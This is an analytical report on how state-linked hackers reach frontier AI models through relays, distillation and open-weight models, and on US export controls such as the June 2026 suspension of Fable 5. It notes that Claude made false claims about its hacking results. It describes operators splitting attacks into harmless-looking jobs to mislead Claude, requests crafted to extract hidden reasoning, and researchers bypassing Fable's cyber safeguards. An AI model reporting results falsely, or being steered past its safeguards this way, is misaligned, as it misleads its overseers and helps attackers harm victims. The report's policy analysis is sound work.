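Distillation begins with a large set of prompts, which the developer sends to the stronger model, the teacher. The developer saves the answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce them one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

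loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the teacher's answers, and p is the probability the student assigns to each one. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting those answers. If the prompts are varied enough, the student also improves on problems they did not include. The improvement remains even if the provider later closes every account involved, because it is stored in the student's parameters.

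CNAS says a teacher model can also remove errors from training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers especially want the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which American companies now hide or summarise. Anthropic says that one laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests meant to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

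How much text this produces is uncertain. In a February statement quoted by Commsrisk, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek's R1 reportedly learned from. CNAS overstates this difference when it says that even a third would be larger "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, according to SCSP, which at the same average length would contain less text than R1's examples.

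At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A model the size of the one in the worked intrusion example could process that many in a month on about 550 to 1,500 accelerators running efficiently. Alibaba could find that many chips in China, so it was presumably attracted more by the quality of Claude's answers, which its own models could not match, than by the computing power saved.

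Nobody outside these companies knows how much their models improved as a result. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models isn't enough evidence, because Chinese engineers also make progress independently. CNAS argues that well-funded companies would hardly make such an effort if it brought them nothing. This is a persuasive reason to think they benefit, but it doesn't do much to show how much.

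Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a model trained on another model's transcripts can gain dangerous cyber skills even if the transcripts contain little about hacking, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. But distillation has limits. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet Kimi K3 never took control of the browser component in the July tests.

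Distillation does not transfer the teacher model's safeguards, because training a student model on useful answers does not teach it when to refuse. The student may also lack abilities that those safeguards kept out of the answers. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distill cyber skills from Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its researchers then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

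Running the student model still requires chips, which is a small problem for China. Iran and North Korea have few chips, but they can benefit without opening a relay account, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. A skill that Moonshot copies from Claude may be available to anyone within months.

### Whether a relay suits a state hacker

A relay lets a hacker use a better model than any open-weight one without owning chips or revealing their name to the provider. The provider sees a request from an account it has accepted, mixed with other people's programming and translation requests. This makes relays attractive to small intelligence services that cannot obtain AI chips.

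But a relay gets around checks on prompts much less easily than checks on identity, because the provider still receives every prompt. If the prompts describe a break-in, the model may refuse or the provider's staff may investigate, even if they cannot tell who is behind it. The staff can also pass what they learn to the victim and to the American government.

Relays also mainly sell models that are already publicly available. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to find a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed. Relays therefore undermine regional bans on widely available models much more than they undermine limits on models released only to a short list of approved customers.

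The relay's operator is a further risk. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security, which itself runs hacking operations, warned developers in June that some relays stored users' data without adequate encryption and that the data could leak or be sold. Hackers who use relays face the same risk, since their prompts may contain the names of targets, stolen passwords and unpublished software flaws. A rival intelligence service could buy these records or run a relay itself to collect them.

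BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services* summarises a study that found nine cases of altered commands, 17 leaks of keys and one theft of cryptocurrency. The researchers also set up their own relay and deliberately leaked its key. Within days at least seven other relays were using it, so those relays' customers could be sending requests through the researchers' server without knowing it. In a further test, a coding agent could run commands without asking for permission in 401 of 440 sessions. A relay operator who altered the model's answers in such a session could take over the customer's computer. Hackers who use agents to break into networks are likely to have given them the same permission.

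Chinese AI companies can also secretly relay requests to restricted models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them and saved the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. As a result, Anthropic received sensitive data from users who had chosen a Chinese service. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, thought he was asking Moonshot's Kimi to analyse a person's movements through hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another, who was working with data from a Russian defence agency, exposed live passwords for a government database through DeepSeek.

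These cases show officials and contractors using AI for ordinary work, but they are not evidence that hackers used relays. The biology cases in Anthropic's report are similar. A platform in countries that Anthropic does not serve gave dozens of researchers access to Claude through resellers and other routes. Some of the researchers had ties to military institutions. State institutions evidently tolerate intermediaries for some sensitive work.

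The direct evidence on state hackers comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group. In May it reported that UNC5673, a group linked to China that attacks governments in South and South-East Asia, combined several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts using relay software, the older of the two programs in Team Cymru's count. Another China-linked group, UNC6201, tried to use a tool that opens premium accounts automatically. Both groups were assembling their own supply of accounts, which avoids the risk of a dishonest reseller but takes more work than buying from one. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, says hackers may use commercial relays to generate malicious commands, but it documents no case of this.

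These drawbacks suggest that a careful intelligence service would use a commercial relay mainly for work it could risk exposing, such as writing harmless-looking code or studying public documents. A contractor paid by results may be less careful. Some large relays also send their traffic through China Telecom and China Unicom, according to a US congressional committee cited by CNAS. Chinese law obliges both carriers to help the country's security services, so Beijing could learn what hackers from its partners Russia and North Korea were working on.

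### What bans and identity checks have achieved

Regional bans keep honest companies away and make access less reliable for everybody else. They also created much of the demand for relays, but lifting the bans would not end the trade, because many customers want a lower price and relays also sell Chinese models that anyone in China can use legally.

Closing accounts interrupts a relay but does not shut it down for good. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts serving Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The biology platform was back within days of a ban in May. Operators expect to lose accounts and set their prices to cover the losses. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them and ban each group at once, which should at least make each loss larger.

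Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. Anthropic can also ask for identification later if an account seems to be reselling access or operating from an unsupported country. Suppliers responded by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks for them. Devtake reports that biometric scans sell for under $30. If a reseller shares an account among 20 customers, a $30 scan adds $1.50 to the cost of serving each one. That is little if the account lasts for months, but if accounts last only a day, the reseller has to pay for a new scan every day. Identity checks therefore work best when the provider also finds bad accounts quickly.

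Safeguards in the model itself have clearly worked at least once, when Z.ai abandoned its attempt on Fable. The agencies' advisory also recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the stolen material less useful. This could work because the customer may not notice. But a provider that wrongly suspects an honest customer would be deliberately giving them worse answers than they paid for.

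American companies would find relays more easily if they compared what they see, because a campaign spread over several providers looks small to each of them. According to CNAS, companies worry that exchanging information could break antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosing customers' data, and Amazon's cloud service promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the models' developers. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share technical signs of abuse, such as network addresses, without sharing the contents of conversations.

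### Legal action against resellers

Reselling access with stolen cards or keys is probably already a crime under American laws on fraud and computer misuse, but the people responsible are hard to reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Wallstreetcn reports that Chinese police have detained at least one relay operator.

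CNAS and Just Security both propose putting offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. CNAS would apply it to relays, but acknowledges that the department did not normally treat answering requests over the internet as an export, so an American company might still be allowed to serve a blacklisted relay. Ten days after CNAS published its paper, the June directive to Anthropic required a licence for access to particular models. Lawfare explains that the department can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation.

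To close the gap more generally, CNAS and Just Security want the president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. CNAS proposes starting with sanctions on relay operators and a ban on providing AI services to the Chinese developers accused of distillation, followed by full sanctions if the developers continue. Sanctions could hurt a company like Alibaba, which does business abroad, but would matter less to a two-person relay whose operators can quickly register a new company.

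Congress is considering narrower measures. In April 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill against the theft of AI models. The U.S. Senate's *S. 5252 BLADE Act* (2026) defines a "person of concern" to include foreigners based in a country of concern, those directed by an organisation there, and anyone abroad who tries to extract an American closed model's abilities without permission. An independent relay in Singapore that only resold Claude to programmers might not fit any of these descriptions, even if some of its customers were hackers.

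Drawing on its research on the spyware trade, the Atlantic Council argues that lists of named companies always lag behind a market of resellers and subsidiaries, and that rules should cover the whole market. The relay trade fits that description well. For part of the trade, payments may be easier to target than named companies. The firms that issue the main stablecoins can freeze sanctioned users' holdings, which would affect relays that depend on stablecoins. But WeChat and Alipay payments in yuan stay largely inside China, where only the Chinese government can easily stop them.

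## What state hackers have been found using

Most state hackers whose choice of AI is publicly known were using American models. This is partly because Anthropic and Google search their own services for misuse and publish some of what they find, while no company can search the machines that Russian or Chinese intelligence services run themselves.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude is still the best-documented case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

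After an operator entered a target, a scaffold built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, divided the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. The operators had misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and each job looked harmless by itself. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the group's own code mainly connected them to the model.

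People decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and what data to copy out. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time in these examples.

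Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work across the whole campaign. It based this estimate on the speed, number and timing of the requests, which arrived several times a second at busy times. The estimate covers only the hacking that Anthropic could see. It leaves out the work of building the scaffold and whatever other teams later did with the access that the group seems to have handed them.

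Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, and Claude made false claims, so the operators had to check all its results. More compute may reduce the need for human checking. By the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic caught was using agents to vet the findings of several different models, which takes more tokens but less of a person's time.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and informing victims and the authorities. Security researchers criticised it for publishing no network addresses, code samples or other traces that would let others check its report or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also gave no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. The company, which sells AI for cyber defence, used the episode to recommend it.

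These complaints are fair, and the only support for the attribution and the 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own account. The method is easier to believe, because other investigators have since found several groups attacking in much the same way, and Vapor Panda did so on a larger scale in October 2026.

### Claude in 2026

Anthropic published a longer set of cases in September 2026, this time with technical traces, covering misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, security experts largely applauded the report, although it had no overall figures on how much misuse Anthropic detects. Anthropic chose the cases as notable or new, so they are a poor guide to what is typical.

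The most serious case for this subject involves a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006. Its activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude at every stage from reconnaissance to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system.

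The group had agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A patient intelligence service was using the model to stay hidden, and its officers still chose the targets themselves. The case is an exception to the idea that hackers who use AI trade stealth for speed, and it fits poorly with Uren's prediction that automated hacking would appeal first to services that don't mind being noticed.

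Anthropic also found a group of Chinese speakers, GTG-10007, who probably live in Changsha. Two were undergraduates in computing and communications. The group had Claude search security products and network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws (zero-days), and tested Claude's attacks on copies of the targets in its own laboratory. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Other agents mapped foreign government networks and collected public American military documents.

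It isn't clear that the students worked for the state. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no agency behind it, and the group's break-ins by hand were all against Chinese victims. One student had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. If the students took the flaws they found to such a company, Chinese law would require it to report them to the government.

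A shortage of chips should hinder the search for flaws more than any other hacking work. In this case, a few people searched for a month with promising results without owning a data centre, because the computing ran on Anthropic's accelerators. Equipment of this kind may be much easier to search for flaws than a web browser, though, and nobody has published how many tokens the group used or how many of the possible flaws it found were real.

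All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In the whole report, the only misuse Anthropic found of its Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of distillation. Safeguards and restricted access may explain this, but the models were also new, and the report would not include any hacker who escaped detection. Withholding the strongest models evidently did not stop the Russian group or the students, though it may have kept them from doing more.

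### What Google found

CyberInsider notes that Google's findings draw on incident response and the tracking of hacking groups as well as its own platforms. Google is therefore more likely than Anthropic to find hackers using other companies' models.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2814, a Chinese group, had used Gemini to look for flaws in routers and file-transfer software. It also reported that another group with suspected Chinese links had used open-source agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. The agents kept a running record of the target's systems and used it to choose their next tool. Google did not name the model the agents used.

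Google's September report, which included the UNC6508 case, found hackers using both commercial and open-weight models, according to SecurityBrief Asia. SecurityWeek adds that one Chinese group was experimenting with a system to automate attacks and what follows a break-in.

By November Google had found what it believes was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that worked out what flaw each new software patch fixed, then attacked sites that had not installed the patch. It combined frontier models with models the hackers ran locally. The victim data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, which are not obvious targets for an intelligence service. Google named no state, and its evidence that the hackers spoke Russian was comments in the code,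 which somebody else could have planted.

The same report mentions a China-linked group building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. It also counts 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but one month's count is not enough to tell how much, and Google does not attribute all 22 to attackers using AI.

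### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russian military intelligence appears to have been an early user of an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to the group APT28. The malware used Qwen, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, to write the commands it would run on a victim's computer. It sent its requests to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, so the hackers needed no accelerators of their own, but they relied on a service that could see and refuse the requests.

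Iranian groups have mostly been found using Gemini. In January 2025 Google found that they used it more than any other country's state hackers. That November Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on the move from using AI for productivity to using it inside malware. In one case, the Iranian group MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script and left its control server's address and an encryption key in the text. Google used both to disrupt the campaign.

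Basu (2026) reported in *Anthropic report* that an operation with links to Iran used Claude to help target American naval forces. This use supported a military attack rather than hacking, so it is weak evidence of what Iran's hackers can do, but it does show that people working for Iran could access an American model during a war with the United States.

The clearest North Korean hacking case is still APT45's thousands of prompts about known flaws, though Google does not say which model received them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had also used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. Their wages help fund the state. Most of these uses helped people who were already hacking or committing fraud. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* similarly describes state-backed groups from all four countries relying on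 language models to research their victims.

None of these reports shows the Russian, Iranian or North Korean government running a large model on its own chips. One would expect this if those governments lacked chips, but also if they had enough and kept quiet about using them.

### Contractors and freelancers

Some of the most detailed evidence concerns people whose connection to a state is weak or unknown. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai who appeared to work alone. His main agent ran on DeepSeek, which he accessed directly. He also set up Claude and an OpenAI model through a relay, but used Claude only to test the connection. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was his.

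The agent worked through public lists of security flaws, dropped an unpromising one and chose another without being told to, but it failed to break into any system. Working by hand, the man stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. He also spent several days targeting a government body in Malaysia. Unit 42 found no link to the Chinese state, and his agents attacked systems in China.

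This case has one of the few signs of an attacker trying to save compute. The agent found 25,209 Chinese installations of a program it was targeting but sampled only about 100, three of which ran vulnerable versions. Unit 42 thinks the narrowing was probably meant to save compute. If the sample was typical, the full list included about 750 vulnerable installations. An ordinary scanning program could have checked the rest without a model, so a better scaffold might have helped the attacker as much as more chips.

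Also in July, AI agents spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security vendor Tenable, reports that they mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and stole at least 2,564 personnel records. The attack then spread to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Each wave used at most eight agents at a time. One modern server can probably run that many, so an attack on a national government need not take much hardware.

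The model behind the Taiwan attack is unknown. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not blame a state. The evidence for a Chinese operator comes from one company, Dream Security, which analysed an archive of the attacker's files and found internal messages in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Tenable thinks the culprit was most likely a contractor or a patriotic volunteer, and considers state sponsorship only slightly less likely.

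States hired outside hackers long before AI. In 2017, American prosecutors said Russian intelligence officers had hired criminals to break into Yahoo. In 2025, they charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, and said the company had asked the Chinese security services for about $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox it broke into. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro on one of AISI's test networks cost about $42. At that price, $10,000 would pay for nearly 240 attempts, though a test network is a different target from a particular person's inbox.

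AI should therefore increase the number of people who can offer a government something worth buying. One French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he tracked, and free scaffolds let newcomers skip much of the programming that GTG-1002 had to do. Contractors can also bring their own access to a model, so a state short of chips can buy stolen documents without having to find accelerators.

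It is less certain that governments will use contractors more. A ministry that needed ten hackers for a job may now need one, and it can hire that one itself. Contractors can also expose their clients. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai operator because his agent accidentally put its whole workspace on the internet, including his target lists and passwords to AI services. The attacker in Taiwan somehow lost control of an archive too. Contractors look most useful for collecting whatever is easy to get from many places, and least useful against a target that a government must not alert.

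Contractors help a state deny responsibility. International law holds a state responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but such a link is difficult to prove if the hackers break in on their own initiative and sell the results later. Shared tools make it even harder, because an investigator can no longer infer from a skilful attack that a government was behind it. Tenable found that three unconnected attackers had similar abilities and methods because they had built on the same sort of free software, and Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about rented malware.

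### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases. It includes several whose link to a state is doubtful, because they show what hackers like these could do for a state.

| Actor | Model | How they reached it | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, China | Claude | Accounts with Anthropic | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006, Russia | Claude | Not disclosed | More than 20 targets; mail from at least eight organisations |
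| GTG-10007, Chinese students; state link unproven | Claude | Not disclosed | About 50 targets; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| UNC2814, China | Gemini | Google's service | Research on flaws; no intrusion described |
| UNC5673, China | Gemini, Claude and OpenAI models | Pooled accounts | Not disclosed |
| MuddyWater, Iran | Gemini | Google's service | Exposed its own server; Google disrupted the campaign |
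| APT45, North Korea | Not named | Not disclosed | Tested attacks on known flaws |
| APT28, Russia | Qwen, an open-weight model | Hugging Face's service | Malware used against Ukraine |
| UNC6508, suspected; China | Open-weight models | Victims' cloud accounts | Ran AI inside networks it had broken into |
| Vapor Panda, China | DeepSeek and a commercial model | Not fully disclosed | More than 200 organisations targeted |
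| Attacker in Taiwan; state link uncertain | Unknown | Unknown | 85 accounts compromised |
| Zhuhai operator; no known state link | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | AI attacks failed; manual ones succeeded |
| Russian speakers; no state named | Frontier and local models | Not disclosed | French websites targeted |

### How the search for cases distorts the record

It would be a mistake to count the rows and conclude that state hackers prefer American models. Suppose that a share *s* of all AI-run campaigns use American services, that outsiders discover a fraction *d* of those, and that they discover a smaller fraction *h* of the rest. The American share of the known cases is then:

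(s × d) ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × h)

The record of known cases could look much as it does even if most state hackers ran open-weight models privately. In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of campaigns use American services, and investigators discover half of those but only one in forty of the others. American services would then account for 83 per cent of the known cases.

Open-weight models turn up often when the evidence comes from somewhere other than an American AI company. Every case that Anthropic found necessarily involved Claude. In the last six rows, the evidence seems to have come from malware, victims' systems or the attackers' own files. At least four of those six cases involved a model with published weights, and a fifth involved local models, which were presumably open-weight too. However, six cases are too few for a percentage, and investigators caught only two of the groups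 running such models on machines the groups controlled.

This second group of cases is also biased, because it over-represents people who make mistakes. If the Zhuhai agent had not published its files, Unit 42 might have seen only some scanning and a few break-ins, and no sign of which model was used. Google had a similar problem in May with a zero-day that criminals planned to use on a large scale. The code had tutorial-like notes and an invented severity score, so Google was highly confident that a model had helped write it. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but it did not name another model.

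A security service that runs an open-weight model on an isolated machine would leave even less evidence. Its victims would see fast, parallel attacks, which a conventional program can also produce. That no such service appears in the table is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The recorded cases are also a less reliable guide to how often such hacking happens than to what is possible.

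### What a state risks on a foreign company's service

Hackers who use a foreign model show its provider material that they would normally hide. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's targets, its methods and some of what it stole. Anthropic also learned enough about the Changsha group to describe two members' university courses and one's job applications. An investigator who starts from a victim's network may spend months without learning that much about the hackers.

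Providers can also combine what they see with evidence from elsewhere. The Russian group that used Claude redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to its own servers, and Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 without needing access to Claude. With both sources, defenders can connect the infrastructure to the people who built it. A government that learns of the activity may prefer to leave the hackers' account open for a while and watch, which could reveal new targets every day.

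Criminals and activists have used stolen access keys, which make attribution harder because an attack appears to come from the customer who owns them. One activist campaign ran for a month this way. A state could hide its identity in the same way, but hiding the activity would be harder because the provider would still receive the prompts and the customer might notice the bill.

Losing access to a model is usually the smallest of these risks. A ban can interrupt an intrusion at a bad moment, but a group that keeps its notes and scaffold on its own machines can resume with another account or model. Some groups in the September cases kept target lists, passwords and instructions in files between sessions. A ban does more damage if no other model is good enough for the job, which has become less likely as open-weight models have improved.

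Critics of the GTG-1002 report asked why Chinese spies would risk exposure by using Claude when they could have used a Chinese model. Claude was probably better at long tasks in 2025, and the hackers didn't have to supply the computing power. A group attacking 30 organisations at once may also have found the risk acceptable, since Anthropic could close its accounts but could not arrest anyone in China. An agency with one long-prepared operation against a foreign ministry would have more to lose from being exposed.

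Hackers who use a Chinese provider can still be monitored, though by different people, which could be a problem for a Russian service seeking secrets about China. Even a Chinese freelancer might worry about this, since the Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek to plan attacks on systems in China. A state can avoid such monitoring by running the model itself, if someone will sell it the chips.

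## Whether restricting access hurts attackers more than defenders

Defenders need the same models as hackers, so a government that withholds a model from hackers may also withhold it from defenders. The United States has twice tried to control models themselves rather than the chips that run them. In January 2025 it issued a rule on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two new models, and the company switched both off for everyone.

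### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration's worldwide rule of January 2025 mainly limited chip sales, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. BIS, the export control agency, listed "powerful offensive cyber operations" among the dangers it wanted to prevent. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because officials treated training compute as a rough measure of ability. Open-weight models were exempt. Companies would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights anywhere abroad. Another law firm's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, says officials would normally have refused a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 allies, such as Britain, France or Japan.

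The rule would have made no difference to the state hackers later caught using Claude and Gemini, because they worked through accounts and never had the weights. Nor would it have stopped people who steal weights, because they don't apply for licences. It would have most affected American developers that wanted to install a model in a foreign data centre, including for customers in friendly countries outside the 18, such as Poland and Israel.

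On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries placed in a second tier. The announcement only promised not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster report that BIS formally removed the category for model weights on 19 November 2026. The category was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a different and much broader power.

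### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable was released to the public with safeguards that blocked most cyber work, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

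The government learned of this, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even a foreign employee at its own offices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

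The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as made by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

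Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but the government's conduct gives it some support. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

On 26 June a second letter allowed an approved list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Tech Policy Press reported that it also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained unavailable. In the same period OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an extra filter that blocks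 Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Some of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access to Mythos 5.

### Treating the use of a model as an export

Export law traditionally applies when an item crosses a border. It also covers "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and sharing that information with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But BIS had consistently held that neither using software remotely nor renting computing power was an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

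Rozenshtein considers what else the department might have meant to control. The model weights fit the export rules most easily, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff, some of whom it might need to repair the safeguards. The department could instead control particular answers, such as working attack code, on the theory that they are information needed to use a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block them reliably. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter named the models and no particular outputs, and BIS has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

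The letter cited one power that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows BIS to require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about those services, but they know of no precedent for using this second power against every foreigner. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, which suggests that many legislators thought the department did not yet have authority over it. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

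The November 2026 rule on renting chips avoids part of this problem because it regulates the supply of hardware to a data centre. The law on models is still uncertain, and any company that sells a cyber tool over the internet could receive a similar letter.

### What hostile states lost

The shutdown denied hostile states the use of Fable for 19 days, but little else. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and the Russian and Chinese hackers Anthropic described in September had used its older models, which the order did not affect. If Anthropic's tests are right, a hacker who knew Amazon's technique could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7, which American officials cannot shut down.

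Moonshot AI, which American agencies accuse of training Kimi K3 on Fable's output, was the most likely to have been hurt by Fable's shutdown. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable came out, and Fable was unavailable for 19 of those days. The shutdown roughly halved the time in which Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers before the launch. Only Moonshot could know whether Kimi K3 would have been better without the shutdown.

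The order as written would probably have worked less well than the total shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it would have blocked a bank in Estonia and let in a Chinese customer whose relay used an American's account. Turning the model off stopped the relays too, but it also cut off every American hospital and power company that used the model.

Tech Policy Press reports that officials acted partly because they suspected Chinese organisations could use American models to attack American infrastructure. Cases published since then show that the general worry was reasonable, but not that Fable added to the danger, since the only misuse of it that Anthropic reported in September was distillation.

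### What defenders and allies lost

Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses using the models in their daily work had to stop mid-task. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, and their plans for supplier failure did not cover a supplier legally barred from delivering. The damage was probably limited, because customers had used Fable for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8.

Nearly 80 security specialists quickly signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings said the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A filter can't easily distinguish finding flaws in one's own code from finding them in someone else's, so the repair also has a lasting drawback. Anthropic says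 the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. This affects every honest customer, while a state hacker can switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

Rules based on nationality could hurt countries outside the American alliance system the most. According to IAPS, a single attacker used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026 and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. Mexico was not among the 18 favoured countries in the 2025 rule, and under the June letter its defenders would have needed a licence to use Fable to look for vulnerabilities.

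European politicians concluded that depending on foreign AI was risky. Fortune (2026) reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the decision a step towards making such cut-offs normal. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Macron asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access at will, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that the leaders also discussed supplying advanced models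 through "trusted partners".

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disputes that the order was a "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks it may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not aimed at allies. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access to the models too. But a European power company choosing a supplier has to plan for such an interruption whatever the reason.

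### Whether the controls help China

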